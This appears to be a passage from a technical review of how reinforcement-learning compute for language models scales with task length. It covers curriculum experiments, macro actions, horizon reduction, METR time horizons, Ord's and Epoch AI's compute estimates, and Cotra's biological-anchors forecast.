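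If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.79% of single problems would solve 68.5% of pairs and 39% of chains of five, but the untrained model solved only 35.06% and 3.57%. Extra practice on single problems produced the highest single-problem accuracy but didn't close the gap. The curriculum raised single-problem accuracy by about three percentage points. If errors were independent, that would multiply success on chains of five by 1.2, but success rose by a factor of 2.75. Most of the gain therefore came from skills that only chains require, such as carrying an intermediate result to the right place.

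The failure of training on chains of five alone is harder to explain. Motwani and colleagues attribute it to a lack of useful training signal at that length. But a success rate of 3.57% is one success in every 28 attempts, and by their own formula a batch of a few hundred attempts should give an update with fairly little noise. The successes may have come from a few easy chains. The model would then have failed every attempt at most of the others and learned nothing from them. Repeated training on only 200 examples could also have hurt performance.

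The experiment's curriculum also differs from the one in the paper's theorem, which moves to the next length only after the model has mastered the current one. In the experiment, the model moved on after 200 steps, when it could solve 56% of pairs. To solve half of all chains of five, it would have to get each link right about 87% of the time.

Some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. To test this, Motwani and colleagues gave each model 128 attempts at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, all longer than any in training. The model trained with ordinary RL on single problems did little better than the one with no RL, while the curriculum model solved clearly more chains. They conclude that the curriculum model had learned new abilities. The training may instead have made extremely rare solutions common, since 128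 attempts would usually miss them. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would appear in only about 1% of sets of 128.

The curriculum also improved accuracy on tasks other than the chained problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for US high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.10% to 10.52% with the curriculum and to 6.88% with ordinary RL on single problems. On propositional logic puzzles, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1% with the curriculum and fell to 12.4% with ordinary RL.

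Developers usually have far fewer long examples than short ones, so Motwani and colleagues also tested whether compute could replace some of the long ones. They built four curricula with the same total number of examples but different shares of each length, and trained at every stage until accuracy stopped improving. Curricula with moderately more short examples than long ones did about as well as one with equal numbers of each length, but needed more training tokens. Supervised training on multiplication problems showed a similar trade-off.

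### Chains of competition problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) chained harder problems and tested 25 stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single problems from AIME 2025 and 24.6% on chains of five. R1-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 93.6% on single problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and 0% on chains of 16. If errors were independent, the two models would have scored about 51% and 35% on these chains. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, so part of the drop had little to do with mathematical ability.

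The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B with GRPO on chains of different lengths. By default, the reward depended only on the last answer in the chain.

| RL training data | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH-500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 48.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
| Pairs | 65.4% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
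| Mix of one to four | 57.1% | 32.8% | 47.8% |
| Pairs, reward only if both answers are right | 64.6% | 38.8% | 26.8% |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on single AIME problems by almost ten percentage points but barely changed accuracy on pairs. Training on pairs doubled accuracy on pairs and also gave the best result on single problems. An attempt at a chain covers several problems, so the same number of training steps wouldn't use the same amount of compute.

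Unlike in the GSM8K experiment, the model improved when it trained on chains of four alone or on a mix of lengths. The choice of problems probably explains part of the difference. The researchers kept only chains that the model would solve more than 25% of the time if its errors were independent. The true success rate was probably lower, but still well above the 3.57% that Motwani and colleagues' model started at. R1-Qwen-7B was also larger and had already learned to reason at length. Training without short tasks can therefore work if the model already solves long tasks often enough.

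The last row of the table shows the effect of a stricter reward, which excludes attempts that reach the right final answer despite an earlier error. A model can never earn this reward more often than one for the final answer alone, but training with it led to better results on chains. A model can thus learn more from a less frequent reward if that reward identifies good attempts more accurately.

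### Fewer decisions per task

Adding a problem to a chain makes the task longer, but it also brings new difficulties. Kim and colleagues separated length from difficulty by building tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning at every length and differ only in the number of actions. They studied Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration (finding a sequence of actions that works) and credit assignment (telling which actions led to the result).

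Kim and colleagues made training more stable by reducing the number of decisions the agent had to make. One method let the agent use macro actions, each of which bundles several ordinary actions. The other divided the overall goal into subgoals. Both methods improved performance. Agents that trained with fewer decisions also did better on longer versions of the tasks without further training, which the researchers call horizon generalisation.

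Bundling actions makes success more likely only if the agent is more reliable at each bundle than at the sequence of actions it replaces. If a task takes 40 actions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 13% of attempts. If it can use ten macro actions instead and gets each of those right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 60%. But if each macro action still requires four separate correct guesses, the agent gets it right only 81% of the time (0.95^4) and still succeeds in 13% of attempts.

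Macro actions therefore help most when choosing one is about as easy as choosing an ordinary action. In Rush Hour, an agent could slide a car three squares by deciding once where it should end up, instead of deciding on each square separately. A large software project may not have such obvious ways to group actions.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data could overcome a long horizon without such changes. They studied offline RL, in which a learner learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their simulated robots had to move eight cubes, solve two versions of the button puzzle Lights Out and walk through a giant maze.

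The experiments used one billion recorded steps instead of the typical one million. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Success rates often stopped improving far below 100%. Making the network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but wasn't enough to master them. The data seems to have been good enough, because the methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same recording program.

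Researchers used a combination-lock task with 256 to 4,096 steps to help find one cause of the difficulty in learning long tasks. The training data covered every step evenly, so the learner didn't have to discover the right actions by exploring, but it did have to estimate how far each position was from the goal. A standard method does this by adding the reward at one position to its own estimate for the next. Errors near the goal then spread back to earlier positions, and each position can add a little more error.

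For example, if each link in this chain of estimates added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-step lock would be wrong by about 41. A method that adds up the recorded rewards over 64 steps before using its next estimate needs only 64 links, so its error would be 0.64. In the experiment, the 64-step method had much smaller errors than the one-step method, and its performance fell more slowly as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to help the one-step method.

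On many of the robot tasks, adding up rewards over several steps also improved results without changing the network size. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that reaches it helped on a different set of tasks. On the cubes, methods without such a split struggled to succeed at all. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, was the only method to make substantial progress on all four tasks. It still didn't master them all, and more data didn't always improve its results.

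The build-up of errors in the lock doesn't carry over directly to language models trained with GRPO, because GRPO doesn't calculate one value estimate from another. But Park and colleagues show that a thousandfold increase in data may not make up for a weakness in the training method. They don't regard the weakness as inevitable, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that RL can overcome it.

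Shortening the horizon can also remove information that a learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on segments of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in a simple deterministic task with unlimited data. Suppose a choice between two options at the first step determines the only reward, which comes at the tenth. A learner that counts only the rewards in the next five steps will score both options zero, however much data it has.

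### Shorter attempts during training

Some tasks take so long that training on complete attempts is impractical. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They began RL with a short time limit for each attempt and extended it in stages. An interrupted attempt could still earn a reward because another model graded the code against a detailed list of criteria. With a single pass-or-fail test, most interrupted attempts would have scored zero.

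On PaperBench, which tests how well models reproduce papers, the model scored 38.63 after basic supervised training. Its score rose to 55.92 after further supervised training on long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. For this stage, Liu and colleagues split each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit into the model's context and kept the paper at the start of every piece. The average number of turns rose from 115 to 733.

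RL with increasingly long time limits then raised the score to 62.59. The demonstrations contributed 17.29 points and RL contributed 6.67. RL's gain reflects both the additional training and the changing time limit, so it doesn't show how much better the increasing limits were than a fixed one.

*Reasoning Cache* describes a way to train a model on short attempts and then use it for much longer ones. The model reasons for a while, summarises its progress and continues from the summary. In the main experiment, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its score on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition, rose from 40% to 70% with a budget of 512,000 tokens at test time.

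The test budget was 32 times the training budget. Generating training attempts of that length would have taken at least 32 times as much compute per attempt. The method avoids this extra compute during training, but the model uses more compute each time someone gives it a hard problem. Later reasoning also can't use a result that an earlier summary left out.

Extra tokens may let the model try other approaches or correct mistakes, but they don't increase the number of steps a competition problem requires. The experiment is therefore evidence about longer attempts at the same problems, and it doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems that require 32 times as many steps.

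### Feedback from a teacher model

Another approach is to replace the outcome reward with feedback from a model that can already do the task. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. The student can then learn from every token it writes, even if the attempt fails.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compared this kind of distillation with GRPO in an artificial environment where the researchers controlled what the model had learned beforehand. In some conditions the model could already plan well enough, and in others neither method could help. Further training worked in a range of conditions between these extremes, and for long tasks and low-quality data this range was wider for distillation than for GRPO. The paper attributes the difference to distillation's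 updates, which pointed in a more consistent direction.

The result fits the theoretical advantage of step rewards over outcome rewards, but a developer first needs a teacher that can do the task, and the compute used to train that teacher counts toward the total. When the teacher used procedures the student had never seen, distillation also sometimes damaged the student's understanding of the environment without fully teaching it the new procedure.

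### From short tasks to long ones

A curriculum works best when practice on short tasks makes longer ones easier. In the GSM8K experiment, training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%. After the full curriculum, the model solved 2.22% of chains of eight, compared with none before training. In *R-HORIZON*, training on pairs nearly doubled accuracy on chains of eight. But the ScaleLogic models fell to chance at about three times their training depth. In the planning study, a model that had seen only the basic skills during pre-training couldn't combine them over long tasks, though adding a small amount of long-task data fixed this.

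*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* reports a much sharper failure. Its tasks require a model to transform data tables with a series of software tools. At each step, the model sees the tables produced so far and chooses between two suggested tool calls. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step tasks, completed all 20 new tasks of that length. It completed 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks, even though it could make twice as many calls as a task required.

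The model could learn the longer tasks. A copy trained on eight-step tasks completed 20 of 20, and a separate copy trained on sixteen-step tasks completed 17 of 20, with the same number of example actions in training.

Small errors building up over more steps don't explain the failure either, because the four-step model had apparently lost the ability to choose the next action even when every earlier action was right. The researchers repeatedly put the model on the correct path and recorded its next choice. After the fourth step, it chose correctly 68.8% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50.4% of the time in sixteen-step tasks. Guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time.

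Longer tasks produce more tables, so the model has to find the relevant one among more irrelevant ones. When the researchers hid the contents of every table not needed for the correct next action, the same model completed 20 of 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks without further training.

Hiding the other tables also gives the model a hint about which action is right. To measure the hint's effect, the researchers told the model which table it needed. It then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with all the tables visible and 19 of 20 with the others hidden. The hint therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

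Models trained with irrelevant tables hidden came to depend on having them hidden. In three training runs on sixteen-step tasks, the models completed all 50 test tasks with those tables hidden and none with everything visible.

This was supervised training, in which the model learned from a correct action at every step, so it never had to find a successful sequence or work out which action had earned a reward. The study shows that skills can fail to transfer to longer tasks even without the problems of exploration and credit assignment that Kim and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that RL would fail in the same way. An RL learner trains on the situations that its own actions create, including those that follow its mistakes, which might make it more robust. The study also didn't measure how much RL compute the longer tasks would take.

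The results still suggest why a curriculum shouldn't increase task length too much at once. If the model's 25% success rate on eight-step tasks held for each task, RL could probably continue from there. The model failed all 20 attempts at sixteen-step tasks, so an outcome reward might give it nothing to learn from.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a simulator of simple science experiments. After training only on tasks of at most 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at tasks in that range and 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. Training on a mix of lengths raised its agreement with the reference actions from 70% to 82%, but it completed 27 of 90 attempts, down from 46. The kinds of task also differed between lengths, so length may not have caused these results. They still show that a model can match more of the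 reference actions without completing more tasks.

### From a gain at one length to a growth rate

Motwani and colleagues gave each method the same amount of compute and compared the resulting accuracy. To find how fast the required compute grows with task length, researchers would have to choose a target accuracy and measure the compute each method needs to reach it at several lengths.

Comparing a curriculum with full-length training at one chain length can't show whether the curriculum's advantage grows with length. Suppose the curriculum reached the target on chains of five with a tenth of the compute that full-length training needed. It might also need a tenth of the compute on chains of 50, in which case the compute for both methods would grow at the same rate, or its advantage might multiply with each added problem, as the theorem predicts. Motwani and colleagues stated in their 2025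 abstract that a curriculum achieves an exponential improvement over full-length training, but in the abstract of the 2026 conference version they write that it "could achieve" one.

Macro actions of a fixed length can greatly reduce the expected number of attempts an agent needs to complete a task, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent makes each decision correctly 90% of the time, it completes a task of 100 decisions about once in 38,000 attempts. If each macro action replaces five ordinary actions and is just as reliable as one of them, the agent needs only 20 decisions and succeeds about once in eight attempts. But a task of 500 ordinary actions then takes 100 decisions, and the agent again succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. To stop the exponential growth, the macro actions would have to get longer along with the tasks, or the agent would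 have to become more reliable.

Park and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their methods divide a task into two levels, which reduces the build-up of errors but does not eliminate it. The researchers call for a simple way to handle horizons of any length.

Wang and colleagues measured how fast compute grew under different training regimes and found that a curriculum lowered the exponent in ScaleLogic. A similar experiment with Kim and colleagues' tasks could train agents with and without macro actions to the same success rate at five or six task lengths, then compare the compute used. If the ratio of compute without macro actions to compute with them stayed constant, macro actions would save a fixed share of the compute at every length. If the ratio rose with length, they would also slow the growth of compute.

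## What frontier systems show

In the experiments so far, the researchers controlled how the models were trained. Frontier developers train with far more compute and publish little about it. OpenAI has released charts of benchmark scores against RL compute, and METR has measured the length of tasks that successive models can complete. Neither source gives the RL compute a model needs at each task length, so estimating it from both takes some algebra and several assumptions.

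### OpenAI's training charts

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against RL compute, the other against inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer a question. Both showed compute on a logarithmic scale. In October 2025, Ord compared the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Increasing RL compute by a factor of about 100 raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

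He checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, the next model. Over four tenfold increases in RL compute, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times more compute, so 10,000 is a reasonable round figure.

Ord also compared how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so the second comparison can't confirm the pattern.

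Ord uses these figures to estimate how much more RL compute would be needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump took about 100 times more pre-training compute, which two earlier studies equate with about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, RL compute would have to increase a millionfold. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, the increase would be about 30,000-fold.

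### Epoch AI's reply

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accepts much of this argument but calls the data thin. It points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the slopes depend on a few points, and outsiders don't know the training details.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope on OpenAI's chart depends on the training method. In published experiments with much less compute, a newer method called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If the slope on OpenAI's chart doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more compute instead of 10,000 times more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the total training cost. It expects that better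 methods and more varied training tasks have since improved the returns.

Epoch AI also notes that RL can let a model do tasks, including many of METR's, that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. A score on one mathematics competition leaves out most of that benefit.

Ord had already answered part of the first objection. The November 2025 version of his paper includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute printed on the axes, which confirms the factor of 100. The chart still doesn't give absolute amounts, and its labels don't address the objection about newer methods. Epoch AI thanks Ord for comments on its article, but the two haven't settled how steep the slope is for current models.

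### From scores to time horizons

Ord estimates that each fixed gain in AIME score takes several times more compute than the one before. The AIME problems stay the same length along the whole curve, so this doesn't show that compute grows exponentially with task length. Scores can improve this slowly even if the compute needed for longer tasks follows a power law.

METR's statistical model makes the conversion possible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

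ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β ln t

The number a measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses logarithms to base 2, which changes only the size of β. At the 50% time horizon h, success and failure are equally likely, so the left side is zero and

a = β ln h

Now suppose that RL compute C raises the log-odds in proportion to its own logarithm:

a = constant + b ln C

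Combining the two equations gives

C = constant × h^(β/b)

This is a power law with scaling exponent γ = β/b.

Ord's estimate supplies a rough value for b. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds of success from 1:4 to 4:1, which is four doublings. If that takes 10,000 times more compute, each factor of ten doubles the odds, and b is about 0.3. With β = 1, close to the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's data, γ is about 3.3:

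| RL compute | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 10 | 67% | 2 hours |
| 100 | 80% | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 89% | 8 hours |

In the same training, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score on one-hour tasks by less than the previous one did, but it doubles the horizon, so compute grows as a power of the horizon. If compute grew exponentially with the horizon, each tenfold increase might instead add one hour, giving horizons of one, two, three and four hours. A 100-hour horizon would take about 4 million times the starting compute under the power law and 10^99 times under that exponential.

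If the log-odds of success fell in proportion to task length t instead of ln t, the horizon would grow only with the logarithm of compute, so longer tasks would need exponentially more compute. The conversion therefore depends on how a model's success falls with task length, as well as on how its score rises with compute.

The value of 3.3 is only an illustration, because b comes from a mathematics competition and β from software tasks, and they were measured on different companies' models. A real estimate would need both numbers from one RL run, with the same pre-trained model, tools and token limits throughout. A developer could get them by measuring the time horizon at several points during the run.

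The algebra also assumes that β stays the same as training continues. This assumption has some support across models. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a single shared β predicted held-out results better than a separate β for each model. But these models differ in much more than their RL compute, so the result doesn't show that β stays constant during RL.

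The assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with ln t is less well supported. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve without assuming its shape, the difficulty of tasks for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, γ would be lower in the flat range than outside it.

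### Curves fitted to RL runs

Published RL runs give better evidence than OpenAI's charts about how scores rise with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing training methods, mainly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the average score on 1,000 held-out problems with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

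score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With R0 = 0 and A = 1, the odds of success are proportional to C^B. This is the assumption in the conversion above, with B in place of b.

The curve predicted scores up to about two to three times the compute used to fit it. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

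The ceiling depended on the training method, and Khatri and colleagues warn in conference slides that longer training cannot fix a method with a low ceiling. ScaleRL, which they assembled from existing techniques, had a ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the other methods they compared. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, including the order of the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

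Suppose a model's success rate on ten-hour tasks has a ceiling of 40% under a given RL method. More compute with that method then can't produce a 50% time horizon of ten hours. The compute needed would follow a power law over shorter horizons and then rise without limit, whatever the exponent. Khatri and colleagues measured the ceiling on one set of problems, so their results don't show whether it falls as tasks get longer.

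The alternative is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

score = R0 + slope × ln(C / C_ref)

C_ref is the compute at which the score equals R0. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

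Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid were often almost impossible to tell apart. When the runs continued, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely. The run with coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average scores better. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both forms from a simplified theory in which RL changes how often a model chooses each of its existing reasoning strategies. In that theory, each form is a good approximation only over a limited range, so a close fit doesn't show that the curve will continue beyond the fitted data.

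The made-up example below shows how much the choice between a sigmoid and a straight line matters. The sigmoid starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1. The line matches the sigmoid's value and slope at the sigmoid's midpoint.

| Compute, relative to midpoint | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | 63% |
| 100 | 60% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 109% |

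Cheng and colleagues doubled the compute, and over that range these two curves barely differ. At a factor of 100 they differ by 26 points, and at 1,000 the straight line gives an impossible score. Ord thinks the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of a larger S-curve. His factor of 10,000 therefore applies to the middle of the range, and going from 80% to 95% could take more compute than his slope suggests, or be impossible with the same method.

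These curves describe a fixed set of training problems. They don't include task length, so they can supply b but not γ.

### The half-life model

The conversion from score to horizon also depends on how success falls with task length. In the half-life model, which Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a constant failure rate makes the chance of success halve with each further stretch of human working time equal to h:

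p = 2^(−t/h)

The model uses the 50% horizon to predict the horizon at any other success rate. The predicted 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference between the two ratios within the margin of error.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. On METR's original task suite, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. Given that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, which means 94% success on 27-minute tasks, where METR estimates 80%.

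In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The fitted values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. For k = 0.6, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is 0.15, which would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. That is closer to 27 minutes but still too high. Ord had expected a lower k for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when the fit gave a value similar to other models', though he noted that the data for any one model are noisy.

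A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task, or that some tasks are easier than others and the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. Average success is 56% at two hours and 41% at four hours. If every task had the same constant failure rate, success at four hours would be 56% squared, or 31%. The average falls more slowly because the easy tasks supply most of the successes at long lengths.

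Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull or METR-style shape can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. In one simulation with a constant failure rate and tasks of varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape parameter k was 0.53, lower than the typical value for AI agents.

### What repeated attempts add

METR's data include several attempts by each model at the same task, which helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as likely as completing a similar four-hour task once, whether the tasks are easy or hard. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the 50% horizon. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that it was shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of only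 2.3 to 2.4 on average.

A model that completes a task once is more likely to complete it again than it would be if its failure rate were constant. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. They would expect about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

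This pattern also matters for training, because GRPO learns only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. If a set of training tasks looked like METR's tasks of that length, only about a third would be useful, even though the average success rate was close to 50%.

Zhao used the repeated attempts to test whether failure rates fall within tasks and found no evidence that they do. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the results suggest that the rate rises on average. On the newer suite, the evidence depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the results were unclear for all ten of the strongest models.

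The conclusion also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that a long task behaves like a shorter task that continues. These assumptions can't be checked with the data. Without the last one, the result might mean only that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans. Zhao suggests testing models repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

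METR's data neither establish nor refute the constant failure rate behind the simplest argument for exponential cost. Even if the failure rate were constant at test time, that wouldn't make training compute exponential in the horizon, because training can lengthen the half-life, h. In Ord's model, the chance of failing a task of length t much shorter than h is about 0.69 × t/h, so doubling the odds of success roughly doubles h. If the odds rise as a power of compute, the horizon does too.

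### METR's time horizons

METR's series is the longest record of frontier models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete half the time. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Its tracker lists several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without horizons.

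The estimates also depend on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes, although METR later corrected an error that had made recent values as much as 20% too high. In the January estimates, time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

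This growth is exponential in calendar time. To turn it into a relation between compute and horizon, one would need to know how fast RL compute grew. Suppose that horizons double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year:

| Growth in RL compute per year | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1 |
| 64-fold | 2 |
| 512-fold | 3 |

All three rows fit the same horizons, and outsiders can't tell which is right because developers of the leading closed models in 2026 haven't published their RL compute. OpenAI's charts give relative amounts for o1 and o3 only. DeepSeek has disclosed more, and Khatri and colleagues cite its figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL training, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. But γ is a slope, so it can't be estimated from a single model.

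Even if we knew the compute, the same calculation would give an exponent for anything that grew exponentially over those years, such as spending on electricity. An exponent for RL is meaningful only if the rest of the training stayed the same, and it didn't. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in the ScaleRL experiments a larger pre-trained model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. If a developer improved pre-training in this way and left that out of the calculation, they would credit the whole gain to RL and get too low a value of γ.

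For the same reason, the series can't rule out exponential growth. If each added hour multiplied the necessary compute by ten, going from a 1-hour to a 16-hour horizon would take 10^15 times as much compute, far more than any developer had. That rules out such a steep exponential only if all the models started from the same policy. Better starting policies sharply reduce the number of attempts needed for long tasks, so they could have hidden the steep growth. A shallow exponential could fit the series even without better starting policies, since at 10% more compute per added hour, the same increase in horizon would take only about four times as much.

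Tools and inference compute also changed. METR chooses the software around each model and checks that the model has enough tokens to work with, and newer models make better use of long chains of reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing any reasoning first. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes on 43 benchmarks, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between this three-minute horizon and METR's horizons of hours isn't a clean measure of what written reasoning adds.

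Ord came closer to such a measure by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was probably the starting point for Claude 3.7's RL training. When both used the same number of tokens, Claude 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which RL had taught it to do productively. RL compute and inference compute therefore rise together in newer models, and METR's series measures only their combined effect.

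## How many more orders of magnitude of RL compute

If RL compute followed a power law with the exponents from the logic-puzzle experiments, raising a model's time horizon from 16 hours to a work-year would take about 600 to several million times as much compute, or roughly three to six and a half orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that those exponents apply to tasks measured in human hours. Training in stages might take less compute, and developers could run short of suitable tasks or calendar time before they run short of compute.

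### Cotra's effective horizon length

An influential early forecast treated the relationship between horizon and compute as linear. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula multiplies three quantities:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

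The middle quantity is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model acts before it gets feedback on whether it did well. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave examples of very different lengths. A language model gets feedback on each word it predicts, a StarCraft player gets it after a game of about ten minutes, and a student gets it after perhaps an hour, by checking an answer in the back of a textbook. For evolution, a data point is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

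METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's term because it measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. A model that learned mostly from one-word data points can have a METR time horizon of hours. Cotra's term is also unrelated to the effective horizon of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan.

Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain and one hour of play per data point. Training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which she priced at $200 million. With one second of play per data point, the formula gives a cost of about $56,000.

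She considered three ranges of horizon length, in subjective seconds, for a model that could transform the economy. A subjective second is the experience a person would have in one second.

| Range | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOPs |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOPs |
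| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOPs |

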